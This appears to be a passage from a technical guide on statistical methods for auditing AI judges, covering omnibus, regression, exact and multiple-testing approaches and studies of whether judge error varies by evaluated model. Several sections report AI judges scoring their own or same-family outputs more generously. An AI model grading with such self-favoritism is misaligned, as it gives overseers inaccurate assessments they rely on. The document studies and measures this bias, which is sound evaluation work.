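An omnibus test asks whether any of several groups differs from the others. A common version is Cochran's Q from meta-analysis. (Another test with the same name compares matched pass/fail results.) The evaluator weights each group by one over its squared standard error, computes the weighted average of the group means, and adds up the weighted squared distances from it:

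Q = sum over groups of (group's mean residual − weighted average)² / (group's standard error)²

If all the true means are equal, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus one. This approximation is reliable only if every group has enough labels, because the formula for Q uses the estimated standard errors as if they were exact.

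Take four models with 50 labels each and a residual variance of 0.2, which makes every standard error 0.063:

| Model | Mean residual | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.02 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| B | −0.04 | −0.63 | 0.53 |
| C | −0.02 | −0.32 | 0.75 |
| D | −0.16 | −2.53 | 0.011 |

Because the evaluator runs four tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125. Model D's result is still significant. The average of the four means is −0.05, so Q is (0.07² + 0.01² + 0.03² + 0.11²) / 0.004 = 4.5. With three degrees of freedom, p = 0.21, so the omnibus test finds no significant difference.

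Both results are right because D's test compares −0.16 with zero, while the omnibus test compares the four models with each other. The judge may be too generous to all four by about 5 points, and this shared error counts toward D's distance from zero but not toward its distance from the others. The squared z-scores add up to 7.0, of which 4.5 is Q and 2.5 is the squared z-score of the overall mean.

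The tests also differ in what they detect best. Q tests for any pattern of differences among the models, so one deviant model among three ordinary ones has to deviate a lot for Q to detect it. Comparing D directly with the other three gives a difference of −0.147 and p = 0.045. An evaluator who had planned this comparison beforehand, perhaps because D and the judge come from the same company, could report that p-value without adjustment. If the evaluator picked D after seeing the table, they have in effect made four comparisons, and 0.045 is well above the limit for four comparisons.

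The evaluator can conclude that the judge overrates D by 4 to 28 points, but it is still unclear whether the judge overrates D more than the other three models. With so few labels, the test could easily miss a real difference of 10 points, so p = 0.21 does not show that the same correction would work for all four models.

### When responses share a prompt

To allow for the correlation between responses to the same prompt, the evaluator adds up the deviations from the mean within each prompt before squaring them:

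clustered variance of a mean = sum over prompts of (sum of the prompt's deviations)² / n²

Correlation between residuals on the same prompt can raise or lower the standard error, depending on what the evaluator estimates. With four responses to each of 50 prompts and a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the overall mean residual is 1.9 times what a formula for independent responses would give, so the 200 labels are as informative as about 105 independent ones. The standard error of a difference between two models falls from 0.089 to 0.075, because the part of the residual shared by responses to the same prompt cancels out.

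Q ignores this correlation. The Wald test is a more general omnibus test that uses the full covariance matrix of the group means:

W = dᵀ V⁻¹ d

Here d lists the differences between each group and a reference group, and V contains their variances and covariances. With independent groups, W equals Q. If the four models above had answered the same 50 prompts with a correlation of 0.3, W would be 6.4 and p would fall from 0.21 to 0.09. D's own test would not change, because it uses only one response per prompt.

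Crayton used a Wald test to compare the scorer's false-positive rates under six prompts, and the result was inconclusive (chi-squared = 9.1 on five degrees of freedom, p = 0.105). The test included only the 164 responses that the reference rater had marked negative, because only those could be false positives. Some of these responses came from the same item, so the regression clustered them by item (102 items) and adjusted for the model.

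### Regression

Regression covers the same comparisons and can also handle continuous features such as length. Each sense of "differs" has its own equation:

| Comparison | Outcome | Predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean residual | Residual | Group or feature |
| Error rates | Judge's verdict | Human label, group, and their product |
| Calibration | Human label | Judge's score, group, and their product |

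The residual calls for ordinary linear regression and pass/fail outcomes for logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds. In the error-rate equation, the group term alone describes a judge that is more lenient toward one group, with higher sensitivity and lower specificity. The product term allows the judge to be better at telling good from bad in one group. To test for any difference, the evaluator fits the equation with and without all the group terms and computes the likelihood-ratio statistic:

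LR = 2 × (log-likelihood with the group terms − log-likelihood without them)

The likelihood-ratio statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each added term. Suppose the judge passed 40 labeled outputs from each of the two models at the start of this section, and people agreed with 38 of the passes for the strong model and 30 for the weak one. The statistic is 6.8 with one degree of freedom, which gives p = 0.009. The difference in calibration is significant, even though we built the example with equal error rates.

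The whole calibration equation has the same property. When the judge passes an output, the odds that people accept it are 18 to 1 for the strong model and 3 to 1 for the weak one. When the judge fails an output, the odds are 1 to 2 and 1 to 12. In both cases the strong model's odds are 6 times the weak model's, just as they were before the verdict (4 to 1 and 2 to 3). A regression of the human label on the verdict and the model therefore gives a large model effect even though the judge favors neither model.

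This affects how to read *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which assumes that the judge's underlying score is a rescaled version of the human one plus an effect for each feature, such as length or sentiment. Rearranging this relation gives a regression of human labels on the judge's score and the features, with a z-test for each feature's coefficient. The method can test many features together on a small labeled set, but the assumed relation leaves out random error by the judge. The paper uses the probabilities that the judge assigns to each rating, which removes the randomness of a single verdict but not mistakes specific to an output. If such mistakes are common, any feature correlated with quality can get a nonzero coefficient, as the model did above.

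### The UK AI Security Institute's framework

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, published a regression framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. Instead of computing residuals, it puts the human scores and judge scores into one dataset and predicts each score:

expected score = baseline + grader effect + model effect + grader-by-model effect

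The grader effect describes how much harsher or more lenient the judge is than people overall, and the model effect describes how good each evaluated model is. Variation in the judge's error appears in the last term. For one judge and two models, the relevant contrast is

(judge's score for A − human score for A) − (judge's score for B − human score for B)

which is the difference in mean residuals with the sign reversed. The human scores are essential to it, since a judge may score A above B simply because A is better.

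For ratings from 1 to 10, Dubois and colleagues use an ordered logistic model. It assumes a hidden continuous scale and estimates the cutpoints that divide it into grades, so the step from 3 to 4 can differ in size from the step from 8 to 9. The model can also include terms for particular questions, response length or individual raters. When there are many raters, partial pooling pulls the noisy estimates for raters who graded few outputs toward the average for their type.

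The framework is Bayesian, so it returns a credible interval, or range of plausible values, for each effect instead of a p-value. An evaluator can use this interval to argue that a difference is too small to matter, which a nonsignificant test cannot establish. The evaluator chooses a range of negligible effects in advance and checks whether the whole interval falls inside it. Dubois and colleagues mention a conventional range of ±0.18 in log-odds, or about ±4.5 percentage points for a pass rate near 50%. An interval based on 50 labels per model would usually be far too wide to fit inside that range.

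Whether judge error differs between models can depend on whether it is measured on the framework's hidden scale or in percentage points. Suppose a judge raises the log-odds of a pass by 0.5 for every model. It then gives a 62% pass rate to a model with a human pass rate of 50%, and 94% to one with a human pass rate of 90%. The framework finds no grader-by-model effect because the shift in log-odds is the same, but the mean residuals (human minus judge) are −12 and −4 points. The difference in points is more useful to someone who publishes pass rates, so the evaluator should convert the fitted effects back to points before reporting them.

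All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how often real judges have these biases. Even in the simulated example of self-preference, the relevant intervals overlapped, and Dubois and colleagues say a firm conclusion would need more data. Anyone who adapts the equation to a real sample should also add a term for each output, because the human and judge scores of the same output are not independent.

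### Exact and permutation tests for small counts

A good judge makes few errors, so 50 labels may contain only three or four, too few for the normal and chi-squared approximations to be reliable. Fisher's exact test compares two proportions without these approximations. It holds the total number of errors fixed and calculates how often random assignment would divide them between the groups at least as unevenly as in the data. For the 2 and 10 wrong passes in the regression example, it gives p = 0.025, compared with 0.009 from the likelihood-ratio test.

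Fisher's test tends to give p-values that are too large. A common adjustment, the mid-p value, counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives 0.014 here. For matched pass/fail scores from 15 to 100 items, Arawjo's simulations favored the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which uses only the items on which two systems got different results.

The same idea works for residuals on matched prompts. If the judge treats two models alike, the difference between their residuals on any prompt is as likely to be positive as negative. Suppose the residuals differ on only five prompts, each time by one point on the 0-to-1 scale and in the same direction. The chance of all five differences going the same way is 2 in 32, so p = 0.06. With a sixth such prompt, p falls to 0.03. Prompts with equal residuals contribute nothing to this test, no matter how many the evaluator labels.

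A permutation test extends the approach to several groups and to any statistic. The evaluator computes Q, shuffles the group names among the labeled outputs, computes Q again, and repeats this several thousand times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with Q at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With matched prompts, the evaluator should shuffle the model names only within each prompt. Shuffling them among outputs with the same human label tests error rates instead, and among outputs with the same judge score, calibration. The guarantee is exact only if the groups' residuals have the same distribution, including the same spread. If one group is small and has more variable residuals, a shuffle test on the raw difference in means can give too many false alarms. Q is safer because it divides by each group's standard error.

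Exact tests still assume independent items. In Crayton's balanced audit, the scorer wrongly flagged 7 of 21 negative responses under one prompt and 1 of 38 under another, the largest gap among 15 pairs. Fisher's test on these counts gives p = 0.002, or 0.03 after multiplying by 15. Crayton's regression, which adjusts for shared items and for the model, gives p = 0.16 after correction for the 15 comparisons. With only eight false positives in total, whether the gap is significant depends on the method, so it is better to choose the method before looking at the data.

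If the judge makes no errors in a group, that group's residual variance is zero, so its z-score and its weight in Q are undefined. As a cautious fix for estimates and intervals, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to each group, one that the judge scores too high by the smallest possible step and one that it scores too low by the same amount, and disclosing the addition. The group's mean error stays at zero but no longer appears perfectly certain. Arawjo also warns against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. In the simulations, most of these intervals were too narrow, and with matched pass/fail data none reached its stated coverage even at 100 items. A permutation test is therefore a better choice than a bootstrap for an evaluator with 50 prompts.

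### Correcting for many tests

Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when judge error does not differ between the groups. With 20 independent tests of this kind, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Bonferroni's correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, m, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, however the tests are related. Holm's version is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / m, the next with 0.05 / (m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

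Arawjo recommends two further refinements for comparing every pair of models. Shaffer's procedure uses the fact that if model A differs from model B, model C cannot equal both. With three models, once one pair differs significantly, at most one of the two remaining hypotheses of equality can be true, so each can be tested at the full 5% limit. The Romano–Wolf procedure resamples the data to estimate how strongly the tests are correlated and relaxes the limit accordingly, but Arawjo advises using it only with 30 or more items.

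Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict than using the Bonferroni or Holm correction. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups, instead of the chance of any false alarm. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05 / m, and flags that group and every group ranked before it. Suppose ten categories of harm give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019 and six above 0.05. The limits for the first four ranks are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so the procedure flags four categories. Bonferroni and Holm flag only the first.

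Benjamini–Hochberg is valid when the tests are independent or positively correlated in certain ways. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version, which Maia Polo and colleagues propose for their feature tests, is valid under any correlation but is much stricter. In this example, it would also flag only the first category.

How strictly to guard against false positives depends on how much harm they would do. If a company plans to announce that a judge favors one competitor's model, a single false claim is serious, and Holm's procedure is appropriate. If the aim is to decide which categories to label further, a few false alarms among the flagged categories do little harm.

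### Searching overlapping subgroups

Judge error may be concentrated in a particular combination of features, such as one model's long answers about weapons. With four models, two length bands and five categories of harm, an evaluator can form 89 groups by fixing one or more of these features. A Bonferroni correction would require p below 0.0006 for each group, which is stricter than necessary because the groups overlap and their results are correlated.

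Cherian and Candès use the bootstrap to account for the overlap. The auditor first estimates each group's disparity, which here would be its mean residual minus the overall mean. The auditor then redraws the sample many times, each time recording only the largest deviation of any group's new estimate from its original one, after scaling for group size. The 95th percentile of these deviations becomes a common margin, which the auditor converts back into a bound for each group. In large samples, all the bounds hold together with 95% probability, so the auditor can look through every group and report the worst without a further correction.

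Small samples weaken this guarantee. In three simulated settings with 100 to 400 observations, bounds with a stated joint coverage of 90% achieved only 81% to 87%. Coverage came close to 90% only with 800 to 1,600 observations, which is more labels than most evaluators of AI judges have. The bounds for very small groups are also so wide that the auditor can rarely conclude anything about those groups.

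To flag groups rather than bound their error, Cherian and Candès calculate a p-value for each group and apply Benjamini–Hochberg. They argue that limiting the share of false flags, a looser standard, is enough because a false flag does less harm than a false assurance that a group is fine. In tests on census data, that share stayed well below the 10% limit even with 100 observations. Their proof covers groups that do not overlap, and overlapping groups if the measure takes only the values 0 and 1. The guarantee for overlapping groups therefore covers an indicator of whether the judge was wrong, but does not directly cover a pass/fail residual, which can be −1, 0 or +1. Cherian and Candès expect the procedure to work more widely than they have proved.

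They also test against a tolerance instead of zero. Without a tolerance, a test on a large sample can flag differences too small to matter. In the COMPAS data, they flagged groups whose false-positive rate exceeded the average by more than 5 points, which included nearly every group of defendants under 25. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) combined several tests of this kind with Benjamini–Hochberg in simulations of 1,000 observations in 26 separate groups. One alternative to the ordinary t-test detected more true violations, especially when the data were skewed. Residuals are skewed whenever a judge errs mostly in one direction, so a t-test may miss some groups that a better method would catch.

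If the evaluator has no list of groups in advance, Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the labels in half, fitting a regression tree to one half to find groups with unusual residuals, and testing those groups on the other half. With 200 labels, only 100 remain for the tests, and a group that makes up a tenth of the outputs would have about ten of them.

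## Does the error depend on which model is being judged?

An evaluator can reuse labels of one model's outputs for another model only if the judge errs in the same way on both. Landesberg and Narayan tested this for a calibration function and Fiedler for a pair of error rates, and each found cases where reuse gave badly wrong results. Researchers have studied at length the special case of a judge that grades its own outputs or those of related models, but many of their measurements mix favoritism with real differences in quality.

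### One calibration function, five systems

In the main experiment by Landesberg and Narayan, five systems answered 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. GPT-4.1 nano scored every response from 0 to 100. GPT-5, which costs about 16 times as much, scored the same responses with identical instructions, and Landesberg and Narayan treated its scores as the truth. They rescaled both sets of scores to between 0 and 1. They then used only the base system's responses to fit a function that predicts GPT-5's score from GPT-4.1 nano's, and ran the mean residual test on each of the other four systems.

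| System | Model and instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Llama 3.3 70B, standard prompt | (used for fitting) |
| Clone | Same model and prompt, new random seed | Passed |
| Changed prompt | Same model, told to pick the response that would most improve the user's life | Passed |
| Premium | Llama 3.1 405B, standard prompt | Passed |
| Unhelpful | Llama 3.3 70B, told to confuse and mislead the user | Failed, mean residual −0.31 |

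The p-value for the unhelpful system was below 0.001, under the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125 for four tests. Its calibrated scores were 31 points too high on the 100-point scale. The calibration function had been fitted to responses written in good faith, with no examples of deliberately misleading ones.

According to Landesberg and Narayan, the unhelpful system still ranked last, at about 0.48 compared with about 0.75 for the others. They call 0.48 the corrected value, but it is probably the uncorrected one. If the correction had already lowered it by 0.31, the original estimate would have been 0.79, and the unhelpful system would have ranked first. Either way, the failed test was a reason to distrust this system's score, but it didn't show by itself whether the ranking was wrong.

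The three passes are weaker evidence than they look. The clone is the base system run a second time, so it should pass unless the test is faulty. The other two are also Llama models set up to be helpful. The experiment therefore shows that a calibration function can carry over between closely related models, but it did not include a model from another developer, which is the case most evaluators care about.

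The residuals were measured against GPT-5 rather than human labels, so they also don't include any error that GPT-5 shares with GPT-4.1 nano. A system that passed here could fail if an evaluator used the same design with human labels.

### A judge that graded its own code

Landesberg and Narayan also had five systems write programs for 257 short coding problems, using unit tests as an objective measure of whether each program worked. GPT-4o-mini, as the judge, estimated the probability that each program would pass. They fitted the calibration function on programs by GPT-4o with a standard prompt. GPT-4o with an expert prompt and GPT-4o with a minimal prompt both passed the mean residual test. GPT-4o-mini's own programs failed it, with a mean residual of −0.065 (p = 0.006), and so did a system that wrote deliberately buggy code.

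Landesberg and Narayan explain GPT-4o-mini's failure by the fact that it was grading itself, and advise against using a model to judge its own outputs without such an audit. But the pass rates suggest a simpler explanation:

| System | Programs that passed | Difference from base | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (base) | 87.4% | | |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% | −6.5 points | −6.5 points |
| Deliberately buggy | 56.0% | −31.4 points | −28.0 points |

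The judge barely distinguished working code from broken code, with a Youden's J of only about 0.05 on these programs. A calibration function fitted to such nearly uninformative scores predicts roughly the base system's pass rate, 87%, for every program. Any model that passes 81% of the time therefore gets a mean residual of about −6 points, whether or not the judge wrote its code. The judge did not write the buggy system's code, and that system's residual is also close to the difference between its pass rate and the base system's.

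The mean residual test correctly rejected the calibrated scores for GPT-4o-mini, which were 6.5 points too high, but it could not show why. Evidence of self-preference would require comparing this residual with another, such as the same judge's residual on a different model that also passes 81% of the time, or a different judge's residual on the same programs.

### Why borrowed error rates magnify a mismatch

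Fiedler tested what happens when the Rogan–Gladen correction uses the same error rates for two models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. The true labels came from the benchmark's answer key, so this study had no human raters either. Fiedler set aside a third of the questions for calibration, measured each judge's error rates on Qwen's answers to them, and applied those rates to both models. This imitates the situation of an evaluator who has labels for an existing model but none for its challenger.

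As the first section explained, a shared correction divides the raw gap between two models by J. This restores real differences in quality, which the judge's scores shrink to J times their size, but it also magnifies any difference in how the judge treats the models. If J is 0.5 and the judge is 5 points more lenient toward one model, the correction turns those 5 points into an apparent quality gap of 10.

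The results for biology and math follow this arithmetic closely. All gaps are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's:

| Subject | Judge | True gap | Gap in raw judge scores | J on Qwen's answers | Gap after shared correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | +0.048 | −0.127 | 0.382 | −0.330 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +0.048 | −0.115 | 0.528 | −0.218 |
| Math | Mistral Large | +0.003 | −0.046 | 0.516 | −0.089 |
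| Math | Gemma 4 31B | +0.003 | −0.038 | 0.671 | −0.057 |

Dividing the raw gap by J gives the last column almost exactly. In biology under Mistral Large, the true gap of 0.048 and J of 0.382 imply that Gemma 3's raw pass rate should have been about 0.018 higher than Qwen's. It was 0.127 lower, a mismatch of 0.145, and dividing by J increased that to an error of 0.38. In all four rows, the 95% interval for the corrected gap lies entirely below zero, so an evaluator would have confidently concluded that the slightly better model was worse.

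The problem in biology was that both judges passed only about 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers, compared with 98% or 99% of Qwen's. J was therefore lower for Gemma 3, by 0.289 under Mistral Large (95% interval 0.125 to 0.456) and by 0.347 under Gemma 4 (0.190 to 0.505). Favoritism between related models cannot explain this, since the Gemma judge passed about the same share of Gemma 3's correct answers as the Mistral judge did. The instructions may have contributed, because the judges were told to pass only reasoning that was accurate and sufficient. Rejecting a correct answer for thin reasoning would follow those instructions but count as an error against the answer key.

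Using separate error rates for each model did not fix the biology comparison. Under Mistral Large, J on Gemma 3's answers was only 0.09, and the interval for the corrected gap ran from −0.64 to +0.53. PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the direction of the gap right, but its estimates, +0.149 and +0.137, were about three times the true gap. With twice as many labels, the intervals were narrower and excluded the true value under both judges. Fiedler concludes that when a judge is this poor, evaluators should doubt every estimate.

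Equal errors can also make a poor judge look good. On law questions, Mistral Large's raw scores overstated both models' accuracy by about 39 points. These errors canceled when the models were compared, so the raw gap between them was +0.025, close to the true gap of +0.026. Fiedler attributes this to luck. On engineering questions, the same judge's raw gap was +0.093, while the true gap was +0.012.

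### What the difference in J can miss

Fiedler recommends computing J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against sharing error rates, but one that includes zero does not show that sharing them is safe. In the math results, the difference in J was −0.119 under Mistral Large (−0.253 to 0.016) and −0.030 under Gemma 4 (−0.140 to 0.082). Both intervals include zero, yet the shared correction was in the wrong direction under both judges.

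These intervals are wide partly because specificity is estimated only from wrong answers, and the models got about a quarter of the math questions wrong. Intervals this wide can easily miss a small mismatch, which is enough to put the wrong model ahead when two are nearly tied. Fiedler calculates that the borrowed rates lowered Gemma 3's corrected math score by 5.4 points with Mistral Large as the judge, which is most of the score's total error of 7.3 points.

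There is a further problem, which more labels would not solve. J adds sensitivity and specificity together, so opposite changes in the two cancel. Suppose a judge is simply more lenient toward a new model, with a sensitivity 0.10 higher and a specificity 0.10 lower than for the old one. J is the same for both models. By Fiedler's bias formula from the first section, the error in the new model's corrected score is

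(true pass rate × 0.10 + (1 − true pass rate) × 0.10) / J = 0.10 / J

or 20 points if J is 0.5. The difference in J therefore cannot detect plain leniency toward one model, which is what favoritism would usually look like.

Fiedler's tables contain milder cases. When Mistral Large judged math answers, its sensitivity was 0.060 lower for Gemma 3. The interval for this gap (0.021 to 0.099) excluded zero, but the interval for the difference in J did not. On the engineering questions, the same judge's specificity was 0.159 lower for Gemma 3 (0.073 to 0.245) and its sensitivity was slightly higher, but the interval for the difference in J again included zero. The shared correction gave a gap of +0.208. An evaluator should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, and use J mainly to see how much the correction will magnify any mismatch.

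### Two misleading measures of self-preference

The simplest measure of self-preference compares the scores that a judge gives to its own outputs with those it gives to other models' outputs. Another compares the judge's scores for its own outputs with human scores for the same outputs. Both can suggest favoritism where there is none, as in this invented example:

| | Judge's own outputs | Other models' outputs |
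|---|---|---|
| Average human score | 80 | 60 |
| Average judge score | 90 | 70 |
| Mean residual | −10 | −10 |

The judge scores its own outputs 20 points higher than other models' outputs, and people also rate the judge's outputs 20 points higher. The judge's scores for its own outputs are 10 points above people's scores, but its scores for the other models' outputs are too. Only the difference between the mean residuals (judge score minus human score) for the two groups measures favoritism, and here it is zero.

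The first mistake is common enough that several papers warn about it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a judge may have a high win rate for its own outputs because it is biased or because it is capable, and that evaluators may deploy a biased judge because they assume a capable model is objective. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten judges rated one another's selections as well as their own. Kimi K2.6 favored its own selections by the largest margin, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. No positive self-preference remained after the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges that gave inflated ratings and barely distinguished good work from bad. They also found no significant self-preference in a statistical model that included all ten judges, although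 the effect varied considerably from judge to judge.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposed measuring self-preference by subtracting a trusted "gold" judgment from the judge's score for its own output, which controls for differences in quality. With absolute scores, however, the result is also positive for a judge that scores every model too generously. Pairwise comparisons cancel out this general leniency because the judge has to pick a winner, but they don't cancel out random mistakes. If a judge's own outputs deserve to win 30% of the time and it picks winners at random, it picks itself 50% of the time, so its measured self-preference is 20 points even though it has no preference for its own outputs.

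### A regression for self-preference, term by term

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, set out to avoid both mistakes with a regression that uses human scores to account for quality:

judge's score = constant + judge's leniency + slope × human score + own-output bonus + family bonus + dimension effect + error

The leniency term is how much higher or lower a judge scores than other judges across all outputs. Including it keeps a generous judge from being counted as self-preferring. Each judge also has its own slope, which is how far its score moves when the human score moves by one point. The slope is needed because many judges use only part of the scale. Suppose a judge's score is always 0.5 plus half the human score. It gives 0.95 to an output that people score at 0.9, and 0.75 to one that they score at 0.5. The residuals (human minus judge) are −0.05 and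 −0.25, so the judge overrates weak models more than strong ones without favoring any particular model. The slope accounts for this difference, which would show up in a comparison of mean residuals.

The own-output bonus is the extra score a judge gives its own output compared with an output of equal human score from an unrelated model. The family bonus is the same quantity for outputs from other models in the judge's family, such as when one Claude model grades another. The dimension effect accounts for the possibility that judges differ from people more on some of the six qualities scored, which include helpfulness and faithfulness to the source.

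Nine models each answered 596 prompts, producing 5,364 outputs, and the same nine models served as judges. Three trained raters scored every output on each dimension, and the regression used their average. All three gave the same rating 81% of the time, but their average Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.28 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). Alpha was low because most outputs got high ratings, so the raters would often have matched by chance.

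Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own outputs a scoring bonus, the two older Claude models gave theirs almost none, and Llama 3 8B gave its own a penalty. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they could change a ranking because average scores mostly lay between 0.90 and 1.0.

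The same pattern appeared in most of the robustness checks. Adding a term for response length hardly changed the estimates, and neither did replacing the straight-line relation between human and judge scores with a curve or an ordered logistic model. Removing the outputs of the two weakest models shrank the bonuses slightly, but those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained significant. The results were also similar when the average score from AI judges in an unrelated family replaced the human scores. The bonuses varied more in separate regressions, where most judges had larger bonuses on open-ended questions than on summaries, and Llama 3 8B's negative bonus came largely from the faithfulness ratings.

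### Standard errors that assume too much independence

Spiliopoulou and colleagues used White standard errors, which remain valid when some scores are noisier than others but treat every row of data as independent. The rows here are not independent. The regression can have up to about 290,000 of them (596 prompts × nine evaluated models × six dimensions × nine judges), but they all come from the same 596 prompts. An output's scores on different dimensions are related, and if the human raters were too harsh on an output, all nine judges appear too generous to it.

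If a judge's errors on the six dimensions of the same output have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the own-output bonus is about 2.5 times what a formula that assumes independent errors gives, and a z-score of 2.0 shrinks to 1.3. Standard errors clustered by prompt would account for this correlation. The paper also uses 90% intervals, so with nine judges, about one own-output bonus would be significant by chance even if no judge favored itself. The results for individual judges near the threshold are uncertain, but the repeated finding for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is harder to dismiss.

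### Could noisy ratings explain the result?

As the section on labels explained, noisy human scores can give an unbiased judge a false bonus of (1 − reliability) × quality gap. For a rough estimate, we can treat the average alpha of 0.28 as the reliability of a single rating. The average of three ratings then has a reliability of 3 × 0.28 / (1 + 2 × 0.28), or about 0.54, so about 46% of any quality gap would appear as a false bonus. A judge whose outputs are truly 0.04 better than the others would get a false bonus of about 0.02, as large as the reported effect. A true lead of 0.04 is possible, but it would be big, since average scores mostly lay within a range of 0.10.

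Noise of this kind gives strong models a positive bonus and weak models a negative one. The results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B fit this pattern. The bonuses also fell slightly when Spiliopoulou and colleagues removed the weakest models, which fits because removing them narrows the quality gaps. Mistral 7B fits less well. It was one of the two weakest models, but Mistral judges showed no bonus or a small positive one on most dimensions. The check that used AI scores instead of human ones is also evidence against noise as the full explanation, unless the AI scores are about as noisy or share the judges' biases. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variability among raters can inflate their estimates.

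The data could settle much of this question, because noise in the human scores affects all judges alike. If noise makes GPT-4o's outputs look overrated, the Claude, Llama and Mistral judges will appear to overrate them too. The regression has no term for the evaluated model, so it counts part of this shared effect as GPT-4o's own-output bonus. Adding an effect for each evaluated model would remove the shared part, leaving mostly the extra score that GPT-4o gives its own outputs and other judges do not.

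### Same outputs, different judges

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of comparison to measure family preference. The judges came from four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). For 194 prompts, each judge compared every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own outputs, because a different model produced the outputs from its family.

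A judge's average support for a family is the share of comparisons in which it picks that family, with ties counted as half. It has two parts besides the 50% that an average family receives:

support = 0.5 + quality of the family + extra support from this judge

Each judge's extra support sums to zero over the four families, and each family's extra support sums to zero over the four judges. If a judge's support for its own family is compared with its support for the other three, the result is 4/3 × (quality + extra support), because the others' average falls by a third of whatever the family gains. If the family stays fixed and the judge changes, quality drops out and the result is 4/3 × extra support. The two comparisons give very different pictures:

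| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Same family, different judges | Same judge, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 points | +16.0 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 points | +5.7 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 points | +5.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 points | −0.4 points |

The last column mostly reflects quality (correlation 0.95), although it makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look unbiased. When different judges assess the same family, Qwen and Yi show the same preference. All four preferences were statistically significant, and they averaged 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4).

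A difference between judges does not show which judge is wrong, since the Qwen judge might be the only one to recognize what is good in Qwen's answers. Awuni and colleagues therefore collected human verdicts on 400 pairs. Two raters agreed on 266 of them, and 248 of these had usable judgments from all four judges. On this subset, the same-family coefficient in a logistic regression was 0.370 before the human verdict was added as a predictor and 0.382 after. If the judges had favored answers from their own model family only because those answers were better, the coefficient should have fallen. However, the raters' kappa was only 0.48, so smaller differences in quality could be missing from their verdicts.

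Part of the same-family effect may come from familiarity. Judges assigned higher probabilities to the words in responses from their own model family, and adding this measure to the regression cut the same-family coefficient by 61%. Awuni and colleagues treat this result as descriptive, not as proof of a cause. The judges also reversed their verdict in 55% of pairs when the two responses swapped places. The study counted these reversals as ties, which removes the effect of order but can also hide real preferences. All four model families date from 2024, so the same-family effect may differ in size for newer judges.

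### Same judge, different wrong answers

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) kept the judge fixed and varied the output it judged. Earlier studies had counted how often a judge votes for its own answer when the alternative is better. But a model that cannot solve a problem is often bad at grading it too, so it may vote for a wrong answer whether or not it wrote that answer.

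Their control replaces the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same prompt, leaving the better alternative in place. The measure of self-preference is

probability of a vote for its own losing answer − probability of a vote for the other model's losing answer

averaged over prompts. Roytburg and colleagues applied this to four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons across nine datasets. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and about half of the results were no longer significant. On a set of math problems, for example, Llama 3.1 70B voted for its own wrong answers 28% of the time, but it was 2 points more likely to vote for other models' wrong answers.

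The average of about 10% remaining combines negative values with some large positive ones. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B still favored its own wrong answers by 20 points on the math problems, 19 on general-knowledge questions and 10 on coding problems. These figures come from only 20, 50 and 45 items respectively, but all three were significant. The control also changed which judges looked most biased. On the coding problems, Qwen 2.5 72B had one of the lower original rates and the highest rate after the control.

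Noisy labels are not a concern for math and coding problems, because a program can check the answers. For translation and open-ended requests, either a panel of AI models or a single model decided which answer was worse. If some of these labels are wrong, a strong model's answers that were marked worse will include more that deserved to win than a weak model's will. A strong judge could then be right to prefer some of its own answers that were marked worse. This may partly explain the larger effects that remained on the open-ended tasks. Roytburg and colleagues call for human labels in future work.

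### Using a second judge when labels are few

An evaluator with a small labeled sample can combine these ideas by having a second judge, from an unrelated family, score the same outputs. The estimate of favoritism is

(judge 1 − judge 2, on judge 1's own outputs) − (judge 1 − judge 2, on other models' outputs)

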